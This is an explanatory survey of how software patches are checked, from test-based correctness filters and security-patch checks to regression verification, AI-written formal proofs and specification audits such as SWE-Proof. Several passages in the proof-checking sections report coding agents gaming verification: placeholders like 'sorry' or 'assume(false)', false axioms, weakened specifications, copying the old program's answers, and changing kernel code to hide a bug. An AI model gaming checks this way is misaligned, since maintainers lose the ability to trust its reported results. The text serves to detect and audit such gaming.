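The early test sets contained few patches per bug, because most repair tools stop at the first patch that passes the tests. In *Attention*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a tool that tries every one-line change it can make. It produced 1,988 passing patches, of which 83 (4%) were correct. The team then retested the existing checkers.

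PATCH-SIM could process only some of the patches. It caught 210 of 493 incorrect patches, but it also rejected 3 of 10 correct ones and 65 of 175 developers' fixes. An adaptation of Opad rejected correct patches less often, but it caught only 14% to 18% of the incorrect ones, depending on the test generator used.

Several checkers judge a patch by its text without running the program, on the assumption that correct patches stay close to the original code. In the new set, closeness to the original was no longer a reliable sign of correctness. One patch disabled a block of code by changing its condition to `false`. Deleting the block would have had the same effect, but the checkers gave the two versions completely different scores.

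The steepest fall was for ODS, a classifier trained on features of the changed code. On an older set of patches, 84% of those it accepted were correct. It accepted 243 of the new patches for the same collection of bugs, and only 14 (6%) were correct. Part of this fall came from the lower share of correct patches, which was 27% in the older set and under 4% in the new one. By Bayes' rule, that change alone would have lowered the 84% to about 34%. The rest of the fall came from ODS wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting patches more often.

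A checker's accuracy on a balanced set of patches is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on the output of a search. Researchers still use such sets. The one in *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness* (2026) has 1,105 correct patches and 1,169 incorrect ones, partly because the researchers added developers' fixes to balance it.

### Filters that discard the correct fix

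When correct patches are rare, a filter that rejects most incorrect patches can still do harm, because a correct patch it discards may be the only one for that bug. Song and Oh (2025), in *Enhancing APR with PRISM*, measured this by applying four filters to the ranked output of ten repair tools. In the table, a bug counts as one fix for each tool that produced a correct patch for it, so the same bug can count more than once.

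| Filter | Fixes ranked first | Fixes left anywhere in the list | Patches to review per fix found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 176 | 213 | 2.9 |
| PATCH-SIM | 127 | 156 | 3.1 |
| ODS | 58 | 69 | 1.4 |
| Shibboleth | 152 | 213 | 2.6 |
| PRISM | 185 | 213 | 2.5 |

ODS saved the most reading, but it lost two-thirds of the fixes. PATCH-SIM lost about a quarter of the fixes and didn't reduce the reading per fix. Shibboleth only reorders patches, so it lost none, but it moved some correct ones down the list.

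PRISM, Song and Oh's filter, analyses the code before and after the patch and looks for 66 kinds of change in behaviour. It might detect, for example, that a patch removes a possible crash or makes a function always return the same value. It uses patches labelled correct or incorrect to learn a logical formula that describes correct patches. The formula must accept at least 90% of the correct patches in the training data.

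PRISM's analysis can work better than comparing executions, as one correct patch shows. A charting method's condition was reversed, so the method returned early when it had data and crashed when it had none. The patch corrected the condition, but this changed the path that passing tests took through the code, so PATCH-SIM rejected the patch. PRISM's analysis found that the patch removed the crash.

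PRISM's improvement is small. It removed 329 of 1,348 incorrect patches and 7 of 589 correct ones, which raised the share of correct patches from 30% to 36%. Song and Oh chose the 90% requirement because it removed the most incorrect patches in their experiments without losing fixes, so PRISM may do somewhat worse on new data. The patches came from repair tools working on a single collection of Java bugs. Each of these filters would need to be tested on coding agents' changes to many files before anyone relied on it for such changes.

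A maintainer can still use a filter like PRISM to decide which patches to read first, because a correct patch that it ranks low stays on the list.

### Security patches

The first sign of a security flaw is often a single input that crashes the program. A patch can stop that crash but leave the flaw in place for an attacker to trigger with other inputs, so rerunning the original input is not enough to verify the patch. The patch might reject only that one input, or catch the error after the program has already damaged its memory. It might also remove a safety check, as GenProg did in libtiff.

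Xin and Reiss describe a patch that stops a crash but is still wrong. A Java function that converts text to true or false crashed on the input "tru". A repair tool changed a condition so that the function treated almost every three-character input as a possible spelling of "yes". This stopped the crash for every three-character input, so fuzzing for crashes would have found nothing wrong. But the function now returned true for "@es". If a program used this function to read a permission setting, the patch would have let invalid text such as "@es" grant permission.

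DiffTGen found "@es" in about four minutes. It used the developers' fix as its oracle, but the old version would have been enough, because it correctly returned false for "@es". This kind of comparison works well for security patches, since the old program is usually wrong only on the inputs that trigger the flaw.

A reasonable check of a security patch therefore has several parts:

1. Run the original crashing input with a memory checker switched on, because a program can misuse memory without crashing.
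2. Fuzz the patched program, starting from the crashing input, to look for other ways to reach the flaw.
3. Generate harmless inputs and compare the patched program with the old one. Any difference needs a reason.
4. Write down the rule that the flaw broke, such as "the program never copies more bytes than the buffer holds", and check that the patch enforces it everywhere the same code is used.

New crashes also need checking before anyone rejects the patch. Wu and colleagues mention a valid patch that triggered an unrelated fault already in the program. This can happen when a program that used to stop at the first fault now continues and reaches another. Yang and colleagues found that their adaptation of Opad rejected between 14% and 21% of developers' fixes, in some cases because the fix changed which error the program raised for an invalid input.

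### Rewrites checked against the old program

When someone rewrites a whole program, for instance in another language, the old program can supply an expected answer for any input. The tester can run both programs on inputs recorded from real use or generated for the test, and compare as many outputs as time allows. This makes a rewrite easier to check than most new features, even though it changes far more code.

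When a rewrite is compared with the old program, the old program's faults count as correct behaviour. A faithful rewrite of the original February function returns 29 for 1900, which was not a leap year. If the programmer corrects this during the rewrite, the comparison reports a difference in each of 23 years, and someone has to separate those intended differences from real mistakes. It is better to reproduce the fault first and fix it in a later patch, because then every difference on a permitted input is a mistake in the rewrite.

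The tester also has to decide what to compare. Ye and colleagues counted the same error from a different function as a difference, which makes sense for two versions of one Java program. A rewrite may divide the work among its functions differently, so this rule would raise frequent false alarms. The rewrite has to match the original in what other people and programs can observe: the output, the files written, the error messages and, within limits, the speed.

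A coding agent that can run the old program can also game this comparison, either by having the new program call the old one or by storing the old one's answers. The agent in SpecBench that was supposed to write a C compiler did much the same with an existing compiler. The final comparison should therefore run the new program on inputs the agent has not seen, on a machine where the old program isn't installed.

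## Proving a patch correct against a formal specification

Formal verification can cover every input to a program, even when there are too many to test, with a proof that a computer checks. The proof requires a specification written in logic and shows only that the program meets it.

### Contracts and loop invariants

The formal specification of a function is usually a contract. Its precondition states what must be true when the function is called, and its postcondition states what the function then guarantees. Here is the Gregorian rule as a contract in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

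```dafny
method DaysInFebruary(year: int) returns (days: int)
  requires year >= 1
  ensures year % 400 == 0 ==> days == 29
  ensures year % 100 == 0 && year % 400 != 0 ==> days == 28
  ensures year % 4 == 0 && year % 100 != 0 ==> days == 29
  ensures year % 4 != 0 ==> days == 28
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, the `ensures` lines are the postcondition, and `==>` means "implies". The contract sets no upper limit, so a proof covers every year from 1 onwards.

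Logicians write the claim that code meets its specification as a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. To check a triple, a verifier turns it into verification conditions, logical formulas that together imply the triple. For code without loops, it substitutes the result of each branch into the postcondition Q.

Loops are harder, because the verifier doesn't know how many times a loop will run. Someone has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and after every round. This function counts the leap years from 1 to `n`:

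```python
def leap_years_to(n):
    count = 0
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        i = i + 1
        if days_in_february(i) == 29:
            count = count + 1
    return count
```

Suppose its contract requires `n` to be at least 0 and promises the result `n//4 - n//100 + n//400`, where `//` divides and rounds down. A suitable invariant is `0 <= i <= n` together with `count == i//4 - i//100 + i//400`. The verifier then has to prove three things:

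1. The invariant is true at the start. Both `i` and `count` are 0, so the equation reads 0 = 0.
2. Each round preserves it. When `i` goes up by one, the right-hand side goes up by one if the new year is a leap year and otherwise stays the same. So does `count`.
3. The invariant gives the promised result when the loop stops. At that point `i` is no longer below `n`, and the invariant says that it never exceeds `n`, so the two are equal.

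The statement `count <= i` is also true in every round, but it is too weak for the third step because it doesn't determine `count`. A proof can therefore fail even though the code is correct. Proving that the loop finishes requires showing separately that `n - i` shrinks in every round and cannot fall below zero.

### A counterexample for Patch B and a proof for Patch C

For Patch B, the first `ensures` line becomes this verification condition:

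for every year ≥ 1, if year % 400 = 0, then (29 if year % 4 = 0 and year % 100 ≠ 0, else 28) = 29

The verifier looks for a year that makes the condition false, which means a multiple of 400 for which the code returns 28. It can find one even if nobody thought to test multiples of 400. It might report 2000, which takes the "else" branch because it is divisible by 100, or it might equally report 400 or 2400.

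For Patch C, the same line requires the leap-year test to come out true:

for every year ≥ 1, if year % 400 = 0, then year % 4 = 0 and (year % 100 ≠ 0 or year % 400 = 0)

The part in brackets is true because it includes the assumption, and `year % 4` is 0 because 400 is a multiple of 4. The other three lines follow directly from the code, so Patch C is correct for every year.

This proof is easy partly because the contract closely matches the code. If the contract had also left out the 400-year exception, Patch B would have passed and Patch C would have failed.

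### Solvers and proof kernels

Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and Nagini (for Python) send their verification conditions to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula. If the solver shows that no values can break a condition, the condition is proved. Otherwise it may return a counterexample, which may mean that the code has a fault or only that an invariant or another function's contract is too weak. The solver may also run out of time, in which case the code could be right or wrong.

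Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants. A person or a model writes a script of proof steps. The assistant builds a complete proof from the script, and a small program called the kernel checks it. If the script fails, the assistant lists the remaining goals, but it usually doesn't show whether a goal is false or just hard to prove.

| | Solver-based (Dafny, Verus, Nagini) | Kernel-checked (Lean, Rocq) |
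|---|---|---|
| Who finds the proof | The solver, helped by invariants and other annotations | A person or a model, with some automation |
| What a failure looks like | A counterexample or a timeout | A list of unproved goals |
| What the user must trust | The solver and the translation from code to formulas | The kernel and the logical model of the program |

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in Lean. In one example, a function checks whether a number is not prime by trying divisors up to its square root. The paper's verifier, Velvet, generates 15 verification conditions for this function, and automatic methods prove 14. A person or a model has to prove the remaining one in Lean, which is that a number with no divisor up to its square root other than 1 has no larger divisor other than itself. Velvet's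 method of turning code into formulas has also been proved correct in Lean, so users don't have to assume that it is.

### Proving that a patch changes only what it should

Most projects have no formal specification, but a patch always has an old version to compare with. Regression verification proves that the old and new versions agree. Sayedoff and Strichman (2022), in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)*, reduce the task to a very short program:

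```c
i = non_det();
assert(f1(i) == f2(i));
```

Here `non_det()` stands for any possible input, so proving that the assertion never fails proves that the two functions always agree. No algorithm can do this for every pair of programs, but it is often feasible for two versions of the same program because they share most of their code.

A bug fix has to disagree with the old version somewhere. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, therefore require agreement only where the old version already behaved properly, which they call conditional equivalence. For the February function, this gives one condition about agreement, and the fix needs another:

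| Condition | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: the answer is unchanged, except in century years not divisible by 400 | Proved | Fails for 2000 | Proved |
| Fix: the answer is 28 in century years not divisible by 400 | Fails for 2100 | Proved | Proved |

Like a test against the old version, the agreement condition assumes that the old answers in all other years were right.

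In larger programs, the verifier can compare the old and new versions only on the behaviour that a caller uses. In an example from Charalambous and colleagues, the function `shrink` should reduce a box's width and height by 2, but the old version reduces only the width. One caller reads only the width. A language model proposes a contract for the old `shrink` that specifies the width but not the height. The verifier first proves that the old version satisfies this contract, so it would reject a wrong one. It then uses the contract in place of the old code and proves that the new version gives the same width, so the fix cannot affect that caller.

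The underlying check never reported a false proof of equivalence on EqBench-C, a collection of paired C programs, and it exposed nine pairs that the benchmark had wrongly labelled as equivalent. The guarantee covers only inputs on which both versions finish, so a patch that introduces an endless loop could still pass.

Sayedoff and Strichman's tool also avoids analysing the same functions repeatedly. It starts with functions that call no others. Once it has proved that the old and new versions of a function agree, it replaces both with a single unknown function that always gives the same output for the same input. For recursive functions, which call themselves, it assumes that the inner calls agree and proves that the two versions agree under that assumption.

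This works only if both versions make matching inner calls. Given 4, one version of a Fibonacci function might call itself with 3 and 2, and another with 2 and 1. The tool can make these calls match by expanding the call with 3. Expanding calls doesn't help with two functions that add up an array from opposite ends, even though they always give the same total.

### Keeping proofs valid as the code changes

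The proof of `leap_years_to` uses only the contract of `days_in_february`. If someone replaces Patch C with a faster version that meets the same contract, only `days_in_february` needs a new proof.

Changing the contract affects more code. Suppose the project had verified the original, faulty function against a contract that treated every fourth year as a leap year, and had proved that `leap_years_to` returns `n//4`. Correcting the February contract would break that second proof, showing the maintainer which other code relied on the wrong rule.

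In a larger example, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code agents to help verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system kernel used in teaching (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). Their proof is about the compiled program, so a small change to the source can move many addresses and break proofs throughout the project. After each change, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. Changing a specification was harder, because many files depended on it, and people and agents often found the problems one at a time.

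The proof also helped Kaashoek and Zeldovich decide whether to merge a patch. When xv6 deleted a file, it marked the file's record on disk as free before dropping its own reference to the record. Another process could reuse the record between those two steps. If that process then deleted its own file, the record could stay occupied, with no file using it, until the next reboot. The patch swapped the two steps. Kaashoek and Zeldovich were unsure about it at first, because it handled record numbers in a way that no other file-system code did and might have broken something elsewhere. After proving the whole kernel correct with the fix, they merged it into the main version of xv6.

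Solver-based tools can also avoid repeating work when they verify a new version of a program. *When Regression Verification Meets CEGAR* (2018) describes methods that reuse the results of an earlier verification run in the next.

### What AI systems can prove

Verified software has been rare mainly because people had to write the proofs by hand. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this work language models could take over. "Vericoding" is the paper's term for writing code together with a proof that it meets a given formal specification. Nine models attempted tasks in three languages, usually with five attempts per task, and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

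| Language | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder than Dafny partly because its programs use machine integers, which can overflow, whereas Dafny's integers have no size limit. They think the models did worst in Lean because most of the Lean they were trained on was mathematics. Some of the solved tasks had specifications so weak that a trivial program satisfied them.

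Results from 2026 are much better. Feng and colleagues tested their system, LeetProof, on 50 programming problems, with a budget of \$5 each for the code and proof. With GPT-5.2, it fully proved 28 solutions, while the same model writing Lean directly proved 17. For another 18 problems, LeetProof produced a program but not a complete proof. Aristotle, a stronger AI prover, then completed all 18 proofs, so those programs were correct even though LeetProof had not finished proving them.

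*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes code and its proof together. The system puts placeholders in unproved parts so that the verifier can check the rest after every step. If the proof gets stuck, the system can return to an earlier version or choose a different design. The tests included the classical algorithms in *AlgoVeri* (2026) and several collections of proofs from real projects.

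| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Agarwal and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Write small Lean programs and their proofs | 38 of 189 | 176 of 189 |
| *AlgoVeri* | Write classical algorithms and their proofs | 31 of 77 | 65 of 77 |
| VeriSoftBench | Write proofs for existing Lean projects | 205 of 500 | 432 of 500 |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | Write proofs for existing Rust projects | 797 of 849 | 838 of 849 |
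| VerKer | Write proofs for Linux kernel code | 18 of 60 | 39 of 60 |

VERINA was also part of the 2025 vericoding benchmark, where the nine models together solved 25.4% of its Lean tasks. The new system solved 93%. It uses newer models and far more attempts, so better models account for only part of the gain.

The same system also wrote databases that keep copies of their data on several machines. Each had to satisfy a specification of what users may see while updates spread between the copies. The system succeeded on all seven specifications, averaging 6.9 hours and \$106 each. Ordinary coding agents using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each succeeded on two. Experts had originally spent 9 to 12 months on one of the seven proofs, which took the system 10 hours. Its first design for that database treated all the data on a machine as one object, and the proof got stuck. It then gave each key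 its own small table, which split the proof into one manageable case per key.

Whole projects are still harder to prove correct than single functions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 minutes per repository to write the code and proofs for 43 Lean repositories. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 repositories. The unproved specifications in a repository often depended on the same few missing invariants. Letting agents write the code helped on some repositories, where they replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one, but on others their changes broke proofs in other files. In 17 cases, an agent completed a repository when given the code but not when it also had to write the code.

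General coding agents such as Claude Code can write formal proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code wrote complete Rocq proofs and did better than purpose-built provers. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), Claude Code writes specifications, invariants and proofs in a ten-step process that includes testing and human review.

People still do much of the design work in proofs of large systems. The xv6 proof took 102 days and about 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of kernel code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to work out the main abstractions and invariants themselves, and wrote prompts about three times as long as their paper. Agarwal and colleagues now consider writing the specification the largest unsolved problem. An expert needed a few days to write six of their seven specifications. *SWE-Proof* (2026) applies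 machine-checked proofs to real-world software issues, which normally come without a formal specification.

### Checking that a proof is genuine

An agent can game a proof much as it can game a test. In Lean, it can write `sorry` in place of a proof and get only a warning. Rocq has a similar placeholder, `Admitted`. In Dafny or Verus, an agent can write `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier assume a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows. It can also add the statement it was supposed to prove as an axiom.

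Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of auditing finished proofs by switching off the script that did it. With the audit, 20 of 21 runs on the database specifications produced a genuine proof, and the other ran out of budget. Without it, only 7 did. Nine runs left placeholders or axioms in the proof, and five proved something trivial. In one trivial case, a check that was supposed to decide when to accept a write always refused, so the theorem held for a database that never accepted a write.

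Kaashoek and Zeldovich had similar trouble. When an agent couldn't prove one xv6 function correct, it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, which hid a bug the agent had not noticed. Early in the project, when each function's specification and proof shared a file, agents often weakened the specification to make the proof easier. Putting the two in separate files helped.

A maintainer who receives a patch with a proof can check it in four steps:

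1. Compare the contracts with those in the project. If the patch changes one, review that change separately.
2. Copy only the new code and proofs into a clean copy of the project, and run the verifier there.
3. Search for placeholders and assumptions, and have the proof assistant list every axiom that the final theorem uses.
4. Run the program on a few ordinary inputs. This reveals a program that satisfies its contract by refusing to do anything.

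### What a proof takes for granted

Even a genuine proof depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the proof to apply to the running program. The proof also covers only the kinds of behaviour that its specification describes.

Concurrent code is hard to verify because another thread may change a variable between two lines of code. The xv6 proof handles this with concurrent separation logic, which requires proving that code has permission to use a piece of memory before it reads or changes it. The agents were good at writing these proofs once people had decided which code owned which memory, but poor at making those decisions. Vero has few concurrency tasks, while *VerusWeave* (2026) is a benchmark for repairing proofs of concurrent Verus programs.

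Timing usually needs a separate proof. The main xv6 theorem only limits which outputs the system may produce, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it responds, but they have not proved that every process keeps making progress or that one process cannot leak data to another. Speed is also easy to leave out of a specification. In five of the Vero results, an agent chose a simpler algorithm that was correct but less efficient, which the specifications allowed.

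The contract also needs to list the function's permitted side effects. Otherwise, a patch could satisfy the contract by returning the correct number of days, yet also erase data that its caller needs. For external libraries, proofs often rely on contracts that somebody wrote rather than on the library code. If the February function called Python's `calendar.isleap`, it would be proved correct on the assumption that `isleap` follows the Gregorian rule.

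A proof about the design or the source code may not hold for the program that runs. *TLA-Verus* (2026) has agents prove properties of system designs and leaves the link between design and code to later work. Agarwal and colleagues prove their databases correct in Rocq, then translate them into OCaml, so they have to trust the translation, the OCaml compiler and the software that runs the result. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoid trusting a compiler by verifying the compiled kernel, but they still need an accurate model of the processor.

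The team found a fault in the model they used, the official formal description of RISC-V, a widely used processor design. In the model, after one processor core cancelled an entry in the table that maps a program's memory, another core could write the entry back without checking that it was still valid. The team discovered this when they could not prove that the kernel handled the table correctly. The model's developers agreed that it was an error.

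A second fault appeared when the team moved its proofs from Rocq to Lean. In an expression of the form "A and B", the processor model should skip B if A is false. The tool that translated the model into Lean produced a version that always ran both, so B could change the processor's state even when A was false. Lean's kernel could have accepted a valid proof about a processor that behaves differently from the real one.

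Kaashoek and Zeldovich looked for other such faults by running short test programs on an emulator, a physical RISC-V board and a simulated processor. They then proved that the model allowed each result they observed. Like other testing, this would miss any difference that none of the test programs triggers.

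## Checking that the specification says what was meant

A verifier that works correctly can still accept a wrong patch if the specification is wrong or too permissive. An author can exploit this, but it often happens by accident.

### Valid proofs of wrong patches

Suppose someone reads the complaint about 1900 and writes this contract for the February function:

```dafny
method DaysInFebruary(year: int) returns (days: int)
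  requires year >= 1
  ensures days == 28 || days == 29
  ensures year == 1900 ==> days == 28
```

A correct function satisfies both `ensures` lines, and the original function fails because it returns 29 for 1900. But Patch A also satisfies both lines, so the verifier would prove that it meets the contract for every year from 1 onwards. The verifier would also prove this for a function that always returns 28.

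A precondition can also hide errors. Take the full Gregorian contract and limit it to one century:

```dafny
  requires 1900 <= year <= 1999
```

Patches A and B both meet this contract, because all their errors lie outside those hundred years. An agent that can't prove its code correct for every input can narrow the precondition until the proof succeeds.

Sometimes nobody has decided what the right answer is. In 1500 Europe still used the Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year, so February had 29 days. The Gregorian rule, applied backwards, gives 28. A complaint about how the function handles 1900 doesn't settle how many days it should return for February 1500, and a verifier could prove code correct under either rule. A software company would probably prefer the Gregorian rule for simplicity, while a historian might need the Julian one.

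*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three things people may mean when they call code "verified": the verifier accepted the program, the proof is about the specification that the project supplied, and that specification captures the intended meaning. Searching for placeholders and comparing contracts check only the first two.

### Five properties of a good specification

*SWE-Proof*, by a team from Amazon's AWS and three American universities, judges specifications by five properties. It takes admissibility, soundness and completeness from Feng and colleagues, and adds two that matter for patches to existing projects. An axiom here is an assumption about a function that the verifier doesn't analyse.

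| Property | Meaning | A February specification that lacks it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissible | The precondition allows every input that correct code should handle | Years limited to 1900–1999 | Patches A and B verify |
| Sound | Correct code satisfies the contract | 28 days in every year divisible by 100 | Patch B verifies, Patch C fails |
| Complete | No wrong code satisfies the contract | 28 or 29 days, and 28 in 1900 | Patch A verifies |
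| Sound axioms | Every axiom is true, and none describes code that the patch changes | An axiom that an existing helper follows the Gregorian rule, when it only checks `year % 4 == 0` | A patch that calls the helper verifies but still returns 29 for 1900 |
| Faithful | The specification covers everything the request requires | A contract for this function only, when the user also complained that a form accepts 29 February 1900 | The form can stay broken |

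A complete specification rejects every error in the behaviour it describes, but it can still be unfaithful because it leaves something out. In one of the team's examples, a Django date field crashed when a user submitted an enormous year. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped the crash by treating the year like any other invalid date, so the field returned the text `1234567821345678-1-1`. The developers' fix returns `0-0-0`, the exact text the hidden tests require. Claude's specification allowed for a valid date or a fallback but didn't define the fallback text. Claude's proof was valid, but the developers' fix would also have satisfied the specification.

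In a separate run on the same issue, Claude wrote a similar specification. Three model judges unanimously rejected it as unfaithful, though they accepted it on the other four properties. But they had seen the developers' fix. The bug report, as *SWE-Proof* quotes it, describes only the crash, so someone working from the report alone could hardly have known to specify `0-0-0`.

### How to test a specification

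Most of these faults show up when someone tries the specification on programs already known to be right or wrong.

1. Run the verifier on the unpatched code. It must fail, and for the reason in the complaint. This check is necessary but weak, since both faulty February contracts above pass it.
2. Mutate a correct implementation and verify each mutant. Of the six faulty mutants of Patch C described earlier, the "28 or 29" contract rejects only one, the original function. The contract limited to 1900–1999 rejects four, and the full Gregorian contract rejects all six.
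3. Write wrong code that tries to satisfy the contract, starting with the laziest program possible, such as `return 28`. Also try correct programs written in different ways. If the verifier can show that one of these breaks the contract, the contract is too strict.
4. Compare the precondition with the inputs in the request, the tests and the documentation. The year 2000 would expose the one-century limit.
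5. Run the real function behind each axiom on many inputs, including extreme ones, and look for results that contradict the axiom.
6. Forbid unproved steps, and add `assert false` just before the function returns. The verifier must reject this. If it accepts, no permitted input reaches that line, perhaps because the precondition contradicts itself, and the proof means nothing.
7. Have a person read the specification against the request, sentence by sentence. The reader should look for requirements that no contract covers and for questions that the request leaves open, such as the year 1500.

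The third step can take several rounds. The fix for another Django issue in *SWE-Proof* was only one new line, which clears an object's identifier after Django deletes the object's row from the database. Two wrong programs satisfied an early version of the specification. One looked up how many rows Django had deleted, which would have required an extra database query in practice. The team rewrote the contract so that no program could read that number.

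An agent then wrote 20 programs to attack the new version. The verifier rejected 18, and the tools could not translate another. The verifier accepted the last program, but that program also passed the project's tests because it was the correct fix written differently. When the verifier accepts a program in an attack like this, someone therefore needs to check whether the program is wrong before concluding that the specification is flawed.

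### Turning ordinary language into specifications

Few projects have specialists who can write formal contracts, so researchers have tried using language models to derive them from comments and bug reports. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had models turn descriptions of functions into postconditions. GPT-4 produced a correct postcondition for up to 96% of the Python problems. A postcondition counted as correct if the reference program satisfied it on every test, so even `true`, which rules out nothing, would qualify. The team therefore also measured what share of faulty programs each correct postcondition rejected, and the best average was 81%. On real Java projects, the postconditions caught 64 past bugs.

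One of their examples is a function whose comment says it removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the programmer wanted 1, 3, 4, but many readers would expect 1, 2, 3, 4. GPT-4 wrote postconditions for both interpretations, and only the programmer could choose between them. The postcondition that matched the programmer's intent required every number in the output to appear exactly once in the input. It is still incomplete, because a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

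Newer models also write conditions that can never fail. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example `assert len(intervals) >= 0`, which is true of any list.

*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models write preconditions and postconditions as Python functions that run alongside the program. To pass, a specification had to accept every valid example and reject every invalid one. GPT-5-mini did best on the 2,347 single-function problems, passing 48.6%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, but its specifications passed for only 20.2% of them, while its patches solved 45.8%.

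A model can write correct code and an incorrect specification for the same problem. In one case, the task was to replace each dot in an internet address with `[.]`. The model's code did this, but its postcondition also required the result to contain no dots, so it rejected every correct answer.

The 20.2% figure understates how well the models understood the requests. Of Claude's classified failures on the repository issues, 33.4% came from missing imports or names and 12.4% from checks that never ran. Only 18.7% came from conditions that rejected valid behaviour. When Chen and colleagues supplied working connecting code for 198 issues and asked four models to write only the conditions, GPT-5-mini's pass rate rose from 24.2% to 59.6%. These issues were easier than average, because the connecting code came from specifications that had already passed.

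A model can write a worse specification if it has seen the program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for incorrect programs. When an incorrect program passed verification, it was more often because the program's error had misled the model than because the specification was merely too weak. For GPT-5.5, misled specifications made up 81.82% of these cases. For example, a model that reads Patch B first could copy the patch's error into the February contract. It is safer to write the specification before the patch, or to have someone who hasn't seen the patch write it.

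### Building specifications for 500 real issues

The *SWE-Proof* team wrote formal specifications for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. It could use information that nobody has when fixing a new bug, because each issue already had a correct patch. The team's pipeline works as follows:

1. An agent reads the issue, the reference patch and the hidden tests, and writes a specification.
2. The agent rewrites the changed functions in the verifier's language, once with the fault and once with the fix. The team did this separately for Nagini, Velvet and Lean.
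3. For unchanged functions that the fix calls, the agent adds axioms where it needs them. The pipeline tests each axiom on the real function, and the agent strengthens it if the proof needs more.
4. The fixed version must verify and the faulty one must fail. The verifier must also reject at least 80% of the mutants, and the proof may contain no unproved steps.
5. Other agents, which haven't seen the reference patch, attack the result with wrong programs and look for places where it departs from the issue. A successful attack sends the specification back for revision.
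6. The pipeline removes the implementation and checks that the remaining specification doesn't give away the fix.

In one issue, Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's limits from a simplified set of points. The specification requires a box that contains every point and has at least one point on each edge. Without the edge requirement, an arbitrarily large box would pass. The proof takes as an axiom that an existing function returns all the points, in order, when simplification is off.

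These proofs apply to a model of the patch, because the projects are in Python and the verifiers can't check the projects' code as it stands. The team ran the models and the patched Python functions on about 188 million inputs, including inputs from a second benchmark, and found no differences between them. Nagini's models are in Python and could run directly. For Velvet and Lean, an agent first had to translate the model back into Python, and the team considers this translation the weakest part of its guarantee.

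### What a specification did for Claude Opus 4.8

The team then had Claude Opus 4.8 work on the issues with different kinds of help. The stricter result in the table also requires a proof, and at least two of three model judges must agree that the proved code matches the patch. The ranges span results from the three verifiers.

| What Claude received | Patches that passed the hidden tests | Stricter result |
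|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% | |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% | |
| A correct specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% |

A correct specification raised Claude's success rate by about ten points. Part of this gain came from showing Claude where to make the change, since a specification names the functions involved. Compared with giving Claude only the location, the specification added 6.9 points. The real gain may be smaller, because the token counts in the appendix imply that, over four repeats, Claude solved about 92% of the issues with only the location and about 96% with a Nagini specification.

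Some specifications also contained information that the issue did not. One scikit-learn user complained that a function returned a probability threshold above 1, and suggested limiting thresholds to 1. The developers instead made the first threshold infinite, and the hidden tests require infinity, so a patch that followed the user's suggestion would fail. The team put infinity in the specification, which revealed the answer. Depending on the verifier, between 11 and 37 of the 500 specifications reveal extra information in this way. The team says its results with a supplied specification are therefore an upper bound.

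Writing its own specification didn't help Claude. One reason may be that in about three quarters of the runs with Nagini, Claude edited the project before it had a verified model, so the specification mostly described a decision it had already made. Another may be that the verifier's messages were about the proof. In three runs that the team describes in detail, Claude called the verifier six times, and none of the replies helped determine whether the patch was the right fix.

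### Why the agent's own specifications failed

In another experiment, the team asked Claude for only a specification and a small program that satisfied it. Three model judges checked each specification against the five properties, and it passed if at least two judges accepted all five. A specification could fail on more than one property.

| | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the audit | 46.0% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
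| Not faithful | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
| Not sound | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| Not complete | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Not admissible | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| False or improper axioms | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Claude rarely weakened a contract in the obvious ways, such as narrowing the precondition. Most of its failures resembled the Django date field case, where the specification was correct but incomplete.

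Faithfulness is also the hardest property to judge. The judges could test the other four by running programs through the verifier or calling the real functions, but no program can check whether a specification covers what a user meant. Model judges may be unreliable here. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites research on the benchmark Verus-SpecGym in which running specifications exposed errors that model judges had missed. The three *SWE-Proof* judges reached the same verdict on faithfulness for 83% of the Nagini specifications, but they could consult the reference fix, so they may have penalised Claude for omitting details that were unavailable to it.

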